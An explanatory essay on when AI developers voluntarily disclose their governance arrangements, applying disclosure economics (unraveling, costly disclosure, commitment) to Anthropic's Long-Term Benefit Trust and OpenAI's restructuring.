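# When AI Developers Will Voluntarily Disclose Their Governance Arrangements

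## AI developers' governance documents and who can read them

Companies that develop advanced AI models often promise to serve more than their investors. Some back the promise with unusual legal structures, such as a trust that elects directors, a nonprofit that appoints the board, or a corporate form that obliges directors to weigh the public interest. A developer's governance arrangements are the rules on who elects and removes directors, who can block decisions, and who can change those rules. Many of these rules are in private contracts, so outsiders often know that a structure exists without knowing how strong it is.

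Voluntary disclosure means publishing information that no law requires a company to publish. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly for things like product quality and earnings. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, firms should eventually disclose because their audience takes silence as bad news. A developer with strong governance arrangements would therefore seem to have good reason to publish them. How outsiders should interpret a developer's decision to keep them private depends partly on which documents exist, what each one settles and who can already read it.

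### Control of a company, and the public benefit corporation

In an ordinary US corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, which hires and oversees the chief executive. Directors owe legal duties to the stockholders. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained its own structure in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so these rights all push a board towards stockholders' financial interests. People who might be harmed by an accident or by misuse of the technology have none of these rights.

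A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its founding document. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

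The duty is hard to enforce. Delaware law governs both companies, and under its business judgment rule courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. Only stockholders, not the public, can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that scholars doubt public benefit corporation statutes can hold directors to account for sacrificing the wider public's interests. Anthropic went beyond the corporate form for much the same reason, saying that the form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. An outsider who knows that a developer is a public benefit corporation therefore knows what its directors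 may take into account, but not who picks them.

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. As Zinner describes in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of that vote.

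A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. The foundation received about 26 percent of the corporation's stock in an October 2025 restructuring. As part of the restructuring, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, secured commitments including one that directors put the mission ahead of profit in safety and security decisions.

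### The documents

The certificate of incorporation is a US company's founding legal document, which the company must file with the state. It creates the classes of stock, sets how many votes each class has and which directors it elects, and, in a public benefit corporation, states the company's public benefit. Anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware certificate from the state. Journalists often call this document the "charter", so it can be confused with the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles with no such legal role.

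A careful reader can learn a good deal from the certificate alone. On 7 October 2026, before Anthropic had published its other documents, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) used the certificate to work out which group of stockholders filled each board seat. The LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, also noted that the chief executive could break a tied vote, and it identified no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. The author reasoned that if the override terms (the provisions on who can overrule, amend or dissolve a body such as a trust, and by what vote) were not in the certificate, they had to be in the trust agreement, which outsiders could not read. The definition of "Founders" used in the certificate was also in a voting agreement that Anthropic had not released.

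A certificate also leaves out the stockholders' names. The website AI Lab Watch, which tracked AI companies' safety commitments, studied an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* and still considered who controlled each kind of stock a crucial open question.

Bylaws set out how the board and stockholder meetings are run, including how much notice members get, how many directors make a quorum, and who can call a vote. These rules matter because a group that can call a meeting at short notice can act before anyone else has organized. Companies do not file bylaws with the state, so a private company's bylaws normally stay with the company and its stockholders.

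A trust agreement is the contract that sets a trust's powers, how it chooses trustees, and who can amend or end it. Delaware does not require a trust like Anthropic's to file its agreement, and this one stayed private until the company's October 2026 share-sale filing. Before then, the fullest account came from the lawyers who had drafted the arrangement. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain that it is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Beneficiaries are normally the people who can sue careless trustees, so the agreement has to give someone else that power. It named the company and groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. A separate agreement lets the trustees request information from the company, but the company can withhold some of it, such as customers' confidential data.

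Governance documents can be made public. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, posts its trust agreement and the amendments to it (Oversight Board, 2023). The amendments include changes as small as replacing "Facebook, Inc." with the company's new name.

Voting agreements and investors' rights agreements are contracts among a company and its stockholders. In a voting agreement, stockholders agree to vote in a certain way, often for one another's board candidates. An investors' rights agreement typically covers access to financial information and the right to buy shares in later rounds, and it can include vetoes. These contracts can shift power without any change to the certificate. According to loops, an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate required approval for certain matters from either 61 percent of directors or the one director elected by preferred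 stockholders, but the list of those matters was in a secret agreement.

Outsiders normally see such contracts only when a company prepares to sell shares to the public, because it must then file its important agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as exhibits to a registration statement called an S-1. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's S-1 and found five certificate and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Two more exhibits were irrevocable proxies, which give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes on shares that belong to charities, an arrangement that a list of shareholders would not reveal.

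Board committee charters set out what a committee of directors must review and what it can decide alone. For AI, the most important committee is usually the one on safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of the S-1, according to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL, 2026). Listed companies generally post the charters of their main committees, but a private company can keep all of them to itself. Outsiders then cannot tell whether its safety committee can make decisions or only give advice.

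Public statements of principle are the easiest documents to find and the weakest as evidence. They include mission statements, announcements and reports such as Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress and the trust adds a closing commentary. A company can usually rewrite such a statement whenever it likes. Even an accurate statement can leave out what a reader most needs. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee in July 2026, it described the trustees as independent of management and investors and without equity in the company. In an earlier summary, Morley and colleagues reported that trustees had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments, and that stockholders could go to court to enforce the trust. A reader who wants to judge how independent the trustees are needs both accounts, and preferably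 the trust agreement itself.

### Why the exact text matters

Suppose a developer with 100 shares announces that "a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust". The founders own 30 shares, employees own 12, two cloud suppliers together own 28, and other investors own 30. The trustees have blocked a profitable product. The founders side with the trustees, but all the other stockholders want to strip the trust of its powers.

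If every share votes, the trust's opponents have 70 percent, which is enough to amend the trust if the agreement requires two-thirds but not if it requires 75 percent. If the suppliers' shares carry no votes, only 72 shares count, and the opponents hold 42 of them, or 58 percent, which is less than two-thirds. If the founders also get a special share with 50.1 percent of all votes, the 72 voting shares split the remaining 49.9 percent. The founders' 30 ordinary shares then bring them to about 71 percent, enough to amend the trust at a two-thirds threshold without anybody else's agreement.

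| Who votes | Founders | Everyone else | Who can amend at two-thirds | Who can amend at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 shares | 30% | 70% | Everyone else, without the founders | Neither side alone |
| Suppliers' shares carry no votes | 42% | 58% | Neither side alone | Neither side alone |
| Same, plus a founder share with 50.1% | 71% | 29% | The founders, without anyone else | Neither side alone |

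The announcement is true in all six cases. In one of them, investors have power over the trust, and in another the founders do, even though the trust might one day need to restrain them.

After Anthropic's offering, according to Zinner, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, all of it in a class with no vote on general matters, while the founders' special share had 50.1 percent of that vote. A vote on the trust might count shares differently, because a trust agreement is a separate contract and can have its own rule. Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentioned "sufficiently large supermajorities" that would grow over time, but gave no percentages. The certificate that AI Lab Watch examined had its own threshold for changes to the trust's terms, and also required the approval of at least 75 percent of the board. An outsider would have needed the trust agreement, the certificate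 and the list of stockholders to determine who could overrule the trustees.

### Audiences

Developers do not disclose to the world in general. They face several audiences, some of whom can see documents that others cannot.

Investors in a private company have the best access to its governance documents, because they are parties to many of the contracts and can refuse to invest until they have read the rest. People who buy shares on the stock market rely on the company's filings.

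Employees decide whether to join and whether to stay, and many of them hold stock. They can also force a board to change course. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a class of employee stock with votes on a few matters, which, Rijo reports, holders lose if they go to work for a rival. Employees may know more than outsiders about how a company works in practice, but they have not necessarily read its trust agreement.

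Customers care about governance mainly when they depend on a developer for years and want to know who could change its policies. A large customer can ask for governance documents during contract talks, but an individual subscriber can read only what the company publishes.

Regulators can often read a document long before the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, and the public version followed on 26 October. The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI also worked from documents the public did not have. OpenAI still has reason to explain its decisions to them. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the October 2025 agreement, should its structure get in the way of a share sale at a reasonable valuation.

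The public, including journalists, researchers and legislators, has no contract with the developer and little leverage over it. It is also the group the governance arrangements are supposed to protect.

### Voluntary, selective and mandated disclosure

Mandated disclosure is publication that a law, regulator or listing rule requires. Examples include Delaware certificates and the exhibits to an S-1. A voluntary decision can trigger these requirements. No law made Anthropic sell shares to the public, but once it decided to, it had to file its important agreements.

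Voluntary disclosure is anything a company publishes without being required to. Examples include the Oversight Board's posting of its trust agreement and Anthropic's 2023 announcement.

Selective disclosure, which means publishing some facts or documents and withholding others, is very common when disclosure is voluntary, since a company that may stay silent may also choose its topics. Anthropic announced that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not say how many votes that would take. Companies can also be selective when disclosure is mandatory. SEC rules allow a company to redact contract terms that it treats as private and that are not material to investors, and Anthropic used the rule to remove chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding from its exhibits.

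## The unraveling argument: why silence should not last

Anthropic announced that stockholders could change its trust but didn't say how large a vote they would need, so outsiders had to decide how to interpret the omission. Economists had already answered a similar question about sellers who know more about a product than their buyers.

The idea that buyers should treat silence as bad news grew out of the "lemons" problem, named after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on markets such as used cars. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, every car sells for the price of an average one, so owners of good cars would rather keep them. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (1978), Viscusi considered what happens if owners of above-average goods can certify their quality instead. Once the best do so, the average quality of the rest falls, and the next best have a reason to certify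 too. Viscusi's examples came from the labor market, and Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) traces the term "unraveling" to them. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, turned the idea into a general result.

### Five developers

Suppose that five AI developers have governance arrangements of strength 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where a higher number means that the arrangements do more to restrain investors and managers. Economists call this strength the developer's type. Each developer knows its own type, but outsiders know only the five numbers and not which developer has which, so they start by treating each number as equally likely for any developer. They value each developer at the strength they expect it to have, and every developer wants a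 high valuation. Each developer can either stay silent or truthfully publish its arrangements, which costs nothing and proves their exact strength.

If all five developers stay silent, outsiders value each at the average, 60. The developers at 80 and 100 can do better than that, so they publish. Outsiders now know that a silent developer has a strength of 20, 40 or 60, and they lower their estimate to 40. That gives the developer at 60 a reason to publish, which leaves two silent developers with an average of 30. The developer at 40 then publishes as well, and outsiders can infer that the last silent developer has a strength of 20.

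| Developers still silent | Value of silence | Who gains by publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

These rounds are steps in reasoning and need not take any time, so a developer that can follow the argument to its end publishes at once. The order of the steps does not matter much. If only the developer at 100 publishes at first, silence is worth 50, so the developers at 60 and 80 both want to publish, and the outcome is the same.

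The five valuations total 300 before and after disclosure, so it only redistributes value. The developer at 100 gains 40 and the one at 80 gains 20, at the expense of the two weakest. The developer at 60 ends up where it started, and publishes only because staying silent would now group it with those two.

### Why no group can stay silent together

The argument also works with other numbers. Outsiders value each member of a silent group at the group's average, so unless all the members are identical, the best one is better than average and gains by publishing. The same is then true of the best member of whatever group remains.

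Milgrom's proof covers every possible pattern of disclosure at once. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own behavior, given what everyone else does, and in which the audience's beliefs fit what firms of each type actually do. Let *x* be a firm's type and *v(x)* the valuation that it ends up with. Two things must then be true:

- *v(x)* ≥ *x* for every type, because any firm could publish and receive *x*.
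- The average of *v(x)* equals the average of *x*, because an audience with correct beliefs makes no mistakes on average.

If the audience underrates no firm and its ratings are right on average, it cannot overrate any firm. So *v(x)* = *x* for every type, and no firm has hidden anything that affects its valuation.

If a buyer ignores everything a salesman reports, the salesman has no reason to report anything useful, and neither gains by changing course alone. Milgrom had to rule out this case. He found it unreasonable that a buyer would ignore precise and relevant information, so he considered only equilibria in which the buyer acts on whatever the salesman reports.

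Grossman considered a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with and will never meet again, which gives the seller the strongest motive to mislead. Buyers work out that silent sellers tend to be bad by reasoning from the seller's incentives rather than from experience. That makes the argument useful for something as new as Anthropic's trust, since outsiders have few similar trusts to compare it with.

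In Grossman's model, rational buyers also respond to a vague statement by assuming the worst quality consistent with it. Suppose a seller has a box that could hold up to 100 apples and labels it "at least six." Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more.

"A supermajority of stockholders" is the same kind of statement. The phrase could fit any threshold above half, and a developer with a high threshold could have disclosed the exact number. Grossman's buyers would therefore assume the lowest percentage that anyone would still call a supermajority. The vague statement still helps the developer a little, because it rules out a simple majority.

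Milgrom also considered a salesman who has many pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only a few. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the omitted ones are no better than the worst one reported. This is closer to how a developer might summarize a long set of contracts.

A group can stay silent if none of its members gains by disclosing. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives the example of a centrist politician who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing successor would be better for voters. Voters get a payoff of 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. With even odds, a challenger is worth only 0.5 to them, so they keep the incumbent. If the politician reveals the truth, voters elect the better challenger. The politician therefore prefers silence in either case,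 and silence gives voters no reason to favor either challenger.

In another of their examples, a seller's product has one feature that buyers like to see and a second that can only hurt the seller if it comes out. Sellers who do well on the first feature reveal it and keep quiet about the second. By the same logic, a developer could publish the rules for amending its trust and withhold the prices it pays for chips without looking worse for the omission.

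### The premises

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result and call several of them strong. For governance documents, the eight can be condensed into five premises.

1. Disclosure costs nothing. The relevant cost is much more than the cost of posting a file. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, also count the cost of verification, the risk of lawsuits, and whatever competitors or regulators might do with the information. In the five-developer example, the developer at 40 gains only 10 by publishing, so a cost above 10 would keep it silent.

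2. The audience knows that the firm has something to show. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If some sellers have not, a seller with bad news can pass for one of them. A developer can hardly claim not to know what its own trust agreement contains, but outsiders may not know that a particular side agreement exists, and they cannot draw conclusions from the absence of a document they have never heard of.

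3. What the firm shows is verifiable and complete. A verifiable statement is one that the audience can check or a court can enforce, so a firm can stay silent but cannot lie. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our governance is robust" is closer to the doctor's claim. Completeness is more demanding. Milgrom points out that his buyer can verify even a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. For a trust agreement, that would mean knowing that no other contract changes its effect.

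4. Everyone agrees which types are better, and the audience's opinion matters to the firm. In the example, all outsiders prefer 100 to 80. Real investors might prefer a trust that they can easily overrule, while the public might prefer the opposite. The developers in the example also care what outsiders think. A developer that loses nothing when outsiders think badly of it has no reason to publish, even for free.

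5. The audience draws the skeptical inference. Outsiders have to notice the silence, understand what the firm could have shown, and conclude that the firm has something bad to hide. They also have to keep reasoning. If they stop after the first round of the example, they value silence at 40, and the developer at 20 gets double what it deserves. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing that their own doctors and hospitals are above average even when these disclose nothing. Economists have also tested this premise in the laboratory.

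When a premise fails, silence becomes possible but not certain. Bertomeu and colleagues show, for instance, that all firms may disclose even when disclosure is costly, if very bad outcomes are common enough. Outsiders would then suspect a silent firm of having had one of those outcomes, which makes disclosure worth the cost.

Grossman concluded that if disclosure is costless, a law requiring it is unnecessary, because firms will disclose anyway. But he urged "extreme caution" in extending this conclusion to costly disclosure, and he saw a possible role for disclosure laws where buyers do not know what to ask. For example, a house buyer cannot list every defect the house might have.

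### Stein-Perlman's argument about Anthropic

In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic in the AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He reached a similar conclusion without mentioning Grossman or Milgrom.

He asked whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. Outsiders' three sources were Anthropic's own announcement, a Vox article, and a summary by the company's lawyers, Morley and colleagues. The lawyers described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust could elect most of the board. The third way was the supermajority vote of stockholders, which the lawyers called a "failsafe".

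Stein-Perlman thought a few large investors might easily be able to reach the undisclosed threshold. He added that stockholders might not need to use their power, since the threat alone could keep the trustees from opposing them. Anthropic knew what outsiders needed to evaluate the trust and had chosen not to share it, which he took as a sign that the terms would look bad.

On premise 1, he could hardly imagine how publishing the agreement would do Anthropic much harm unless the terms were weak. He thought this especially true of small details, such as giving the percentages instead of writing "a supermajority". If publishing the full text was a problem, an auditor could read it and publish an impression.

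Outsiders also knew that Anthropic had information to disclose (premise 2), because the company and its lawyers had both described the agreement in public, and a supermajority rule has to specify a threshold.

The agreement could be verified in a way that most company statements cannot (premise 3). Stein-Perlman called its text crucial because, unlike some other policies, it is a legal document that sets out each party's power over the others. He was less sure that it was complete, and he asked Anthropic to publish any other relevant documents and commit to announcing future changes.

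Stein-Perlman's argument met the most resistance over premise 4, that everyone agrees on what is better. He did not claim that a more powerful trust is always better, and he accepted that other groups might need some power over it, if only to appease investors. But his inference works only if Anthropic's audience would think less of the company for having a weak trust. One commenter suggested that the terms might instead be strong, and that Anthropic might not want investors to worry about the kind of turmoil OpenAI went through in November 2023. Others replied that major investors probably knew the terms already, and that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the trust's independence.

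Stein-Perlman then drew the skeptical inference (premise 5), but more weakly than the theorem would support. He wrote that the trust was "maybe" powerless, whereas Grossman's buyers would have assumed the weakest terms consistent with Anthropic's statements. Another commenter objected to "powerless" with reasoning in line with Grossman's. Because an override needed a supermajority, the commenter put the chance that a simple majority of investors could block the trust at under 5 percent.

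How strongly outsiders should have inferred weak terms from silence depends on how often a developer with strong terms would keep them private. Suppose that outsiders start with even odds between strong and weak terms, and that developers with weak terms never publish. In the theorem, developers with strong terms always publish, so silence proves that the terms are weak. If half of the developers with strong terms also stay silent, silence raises the chance of weak terms from 50 percent to only 67 percent. If nine in ten stay silent, the chance rises to only 53 percent, and outsiders learn almost nothing. A developer with strong terms would be more likely to stay silent if it worried about investors or had a general policy of not answering questions. One commenter reported that Anthropic had such a policy for employees who were asked to clarify its commitments.

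## What publishing costs and what it gains

In the five-developer example, publishing was free, so every developer except the weakest had a reason to do it. If publishing costs something, a developer with weak arrangements may do better by staying silent and accepting a low valuation. Outsiders then learn less from silence, and how much less depends on the size of the cost and who bears it.

### A fixed cost

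Economists usually trace the idea to Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and to a 1983 paper by Verrecchia that applied it to companies' share prices. A firm that discloses gets its true value minus a fixed cost, while a firm that stays silent gets the average value of all silent firms. Higher-value firms therefore gain more from disclosing, and only those above a certain value, called the disclosure threshold, do so.

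Suppose that the strength of a developer's governance arrangements is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and that publishing costs *c* on the same scale. Let *x* be the strength at which publishing and silence are equally good for a developer. Every weaker developer stays silent, so the silent group has an average strength of *x*/2. A developer at *x* gets *x* − *c* if it publishes and *x*/2 if it stays silent. These are equal when *x* = 2*c*.

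| Cost of publishing | Disclosure threshold | Value of silence | Share that publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | All |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | None |

If publishing costs 50, even the developer at 100 is left with 50, the same as it would get if everybody stayed silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the general rule that nobody discloses once the cost is at least as large as the gap between the best type and the average one.

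A small cost therefore weakens the skeptical inference but does not eliminate it. At a cost of 10, outsiders should value a silent developer at 10, rather than the 0 they would assign if publishing were free. The same cost keeps a smaller share of developers silent when their strength varies more. If strength ran from 0 to 200, a cost of 10 would still put the threshold at 20, but only a tenth of developers would be below it instead of a fifth. Trusts can range from one that investors can dissolve at will to one that controls the board, so a modest cost should not keep many developers silent.

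Disclosure only redistributes value among the developers, so the money they spend on it is a loss to them as a group. At a cost of 10, four in five developers pay to disclose, and the average developer loses 8. Smith points out that a firm would rather commit in advance never to disclose. (Jovanovic similarly concluded that costly disclosure can be excessive for society as a whole.) Smith's point gives some support to a general policy of not answering questions, like the one a commenter attributed to Anthropic. If a developer adopts the policy before it knows how its governance will turn out, outsiders learn little from its silence. But another developer might adopt the policy for a worse reason, after signing weak terms, and outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart.

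Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, thought that the most difficult objection to his model concerned the manager's motive. The model assumes that the manager wants a high share price now, but if disclosure costs money and raises the price only for a while, stockholders should forbid it. Verrecchia replied that today's price can matter for good reasons, for example when a company plans to issue more shares or pay for an acquisition with its own stock. The leading AI developers need a lot of outside capital, so the assumption fits them better than it fits most companies.

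He also suggested that the cost of disclosure can fall over time, which would explain why some companies delay news they will eventually have to release. A developer could keep its trust agreement private while negotiating with investors and publish it afterward.

### Costs that outsiders cannot see

When the cost is the same for everyone, no firm publishes news below the threshold. In practice, companies publish bad news quite often. Bertomeu and colleagues explain this by assuming that each firm has its own cost, which outsiders do not know. A firm discloses if its value minus its cost is at least as high as the value of silence. Firms with low costs therefore publish weak news, and firms with high costs keep quiet about fairly good news.

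Suppose that publishing costs nothing for three out of four developers and 40 for the fourth, and that outsiders cannot tell which developers face the cost. Outsiders then value a silent developer at 20, so developers with no cost publish if their strength is above 20, and those with the high cost publish only if it is above 60. Half of the silent developers have no cost and an average strength of 10, and the other half have the high cost and an average strength of 30, so the group's average is 20. A no-cost developer at 25 publishes, although its arrangements are much weaker than the average of 50 across all developers, while a high-cost developer at 55 stays silent.

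The average cost in this example is 10. If every developer's cost were exactly 10, silence would be worth only 10, and 80 percent would publish instead of 70 percent. Bertomeu and colleagues similarly find that when costs follow a bell curve and are low on average, more uncertainty about them means less disclosure.

They tested the model on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to forecast their own earnings. Their results imply that a company had about a 34 percent chance of issuing a forecast if its earnings matched analysts' expectations, and about a 38 percent chance if its earnings were one standard deviation better. The quality of the news therefore explained only a little of the difference between companies that issued forecasts and those that didn't. Investors marked down silent companies by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

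The estimated costs varied so much that about a third of the companies stood to gain from forecasting even without any effect on their valuation. Such a company might fear a lawsuit if it withheld bad news. The estimates depend on the assumption that a company's cost is unrelated to its news, and they concern earnings forecasts, which companies make every year. A trust agreement is a single document that changes rarely, so we can learn little from the size of the estimates about the cost of publishing one.

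The model is still useful for judging an AI developer's silence. If a company says little about anything, it probably has a high cost of disclosure, and its silence about its trust's terms is weak evidence that they are bad. If a company publishes long reports on its safety policies and trustees but omits the override terms, a general dislike of disclosure is a poor explanation for the omission.

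### What it costs to publish governance documents

One drawback is that publishing may breach confidentiality agreements with investors and suppliers. The developer can ask for their consent, though, and it can remove the sensitive parts, as Anthropic did with the chip prices in its filed exhibits. Voting thresholds reveal much less about a supplier's business than chip prices do.

Publication can also weaken a developer's position in negotiations. If the developer has given one investor a veto, others may ask for one too. But an investor about to put in a large sum will normally read the documents first, so publication mainly affects parties outside the current negotiations. These include rival developers, which could quote the same terms when they negotiate with the same investors.

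Publishing exact voting thresholds could show a hostile buyer how many votes it needs. This risk is small for most AI developers, because buyers can rarely acquire a large stake in a private company without its consent, and a listed company has to file its main governance documents anyway. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote would stop an outside buyer from winning that vote. A more realistic worry is that publication could prompt small stockholders to organize. Unlike the largest investors, they may not know how close they are to having enough votes together to overrule the trustees.

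Published promises also carry legal risk, because people who relied on them can sue if they turn out to be false. But a trust agreement binds its parties whether or not it is published, and publishing Anthropic's would not have given the public a right to enforce it. The full text might even be safer than a summary, which is more likely to mislead. Publication does make it easier for outsiders to notice a breach and to compare the agreement with executives' statements about it, but that is a problem mainly for a developer that has broken its own rules or exaggerated them.

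Publishing an agreement can also make later changes embarrassing, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one, and a reduction in the trustees' powers will probably make the news. This risk is small for a developer that expects to keep its terms.

Smith reports that critics of the fixed-cost model often argue that the cost should depend on the firm's value. For governance documents it probably does. Publicly amending a document would mostly embarrass developers whose commitments are weak or temporary. This makes silence look worse than in the fixed-cost model, because a developer with strong, settled terms would have little reason to stay silent. Investor objections have the opposite effect, since investors are most likely to object to a trust that can really restrain them.

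When the cost of publishing rises with strength, it can lead either every developer or none to publish. Suppose that strength is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that publishing costs each developer a fixed share of its strength. The average strength of any silent group is then half that of its best developer. If the share is 40 percent, the best developer keeps 60 percent of its strength by publishing, which is more than the group's average, so it publishes, and eventually everyone does. If the share is 60 percent, even the best developer does worse by publishing, so nobody does. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that this is Akerlof's market for lemons in another form.

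Most of these drawbacks look small for a developer whose terms are strong and unlikely to change. The main exception is investors' objections, and outsiders will find it hard to judge how serious those are.

### Information that rivals can use

The costs are easier to see when a disclosure helps competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies an AI laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own model. If the laboratory publishes a warning, other people can protect themselves, but rivals can infer that it has made progress and may speed up their own research. Ding's leading example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic announced the findings in April 2026 while restricting access to the model, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

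In Ding's model, a warning proves that the danger is real but does not directly reveal how advanced the laboratory is. More advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. Rivals know this, so they infer less progress from a warning than they otherwise would.

In one numerical illustration, 70 percent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced. Only 18 percent of the advanced ones publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others, so a laboratory that issues a warning has a 60 percent chance of being advanced. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, and warnings slightly reduce the risk of an accident. When Ding raises the reward for reporting, more laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning and the risk of an accident rises.

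Adding a confidential way to report to the people who can fix the problem works better. Advanced laboratories use it for some of their reports, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so only the direction of these effects is informative.

An older model by Wagenhofer (1990) has a similar structure. A firm wants investors to think well of it, but an opponent, such as a possible competitor, will harm the firm if the news is too good. According to Smith, the firm may then disclose only middling news, hiding bad news from investors and very good news from the opponent.

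Smith suggests asking whether good news for the firm would lead competitors to produce more. It often would if the news is a technical breakthrough that others could copy or strong demand in a shared market. Knowing the voting threshold in a trust agreement does not help a rival train a better model. A rival might conclude that trustees could delay the developer's next release, and plan its own around that, but this gives it much less to act on than news of a new capability would. An AI developer can therefore have good reasons to keep its technical findings confidential, but those reasons do little to justify withholding its override terms.

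### Commitments that others can see

A confidential report about a dangerous capability can still be useful, because the people who receive it can fix the problem. But part of the value of governance arrangements comes from changing what other people expect. If job candidates and investors believe that a trust can stop a reckless release, candidates may be more willing to join, and investors have less reason to press the chief executive for such a release.

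Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, credit Thomas Schelling's 1960 work with the idea that a binding, public contract with a third party can serve as a commitment. They illustrate it with a bargaining game in which a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who will take $1 over nothing gets offered $1. But if the responder can hire an agent whose contract pays only for refusing the $1 or accepting the $5, and the proposer can see that contract, the only sensible offer is $5.

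Tough contract terms may gain nothing if they are secret, because the other side cannot react to terms it cannot see. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that a secret contract cannot work as a commitment when everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of hiring an agent, and that the agent and the person who hires them have the same preferences about money and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail in practice, in which case a secret contract written for other reasons, such as to motivate the agent, can still work as a commitment.

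Koçkesen and Ok found another way for a hidden contract to have an effect. In their game, the proposer can see whether the other player has hired an agent, but not on what terms. In one kind of outcome, the player does not hire an agent, because the proposer would assume the terms were weak. In the other, the player hires an agent on tough terms and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second more reasonable, since nobody would pay for an agent and then sign a contract that gained nothing.

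The same reasoning applies less well to Anthropic's trust. Before outsiders could read the agreement, they might have inferred that the trust had real power, because a company would be unlikely to create a powerless one. But a weak trust can still earn a developer goodwill from people who assume it is strong, whereas a weak contract is useless to the player in the game. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the player and the agent cannot renegotiate once the game has begun. Outsiders cannot assume this about a trust unless they have read the override terms.

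Even a contract that outsiders can partly see may not be enough. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side sees the first move with even a little noise. Suppose outsiders are sure that a developer has set up a strong trust, but they can see only a slightly ambiguous summary of it. If the summary makes the trust look weak, they will blame the ambiguity. The developer could then choose a weak trust without changing anyone's mind, so outsiders have no reason to be sure that it is strong. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, reached a similar result for cases where the other side can see the first move perfectly but must spend a little time or effort to look, as outsiders must to read a long legal agreement.

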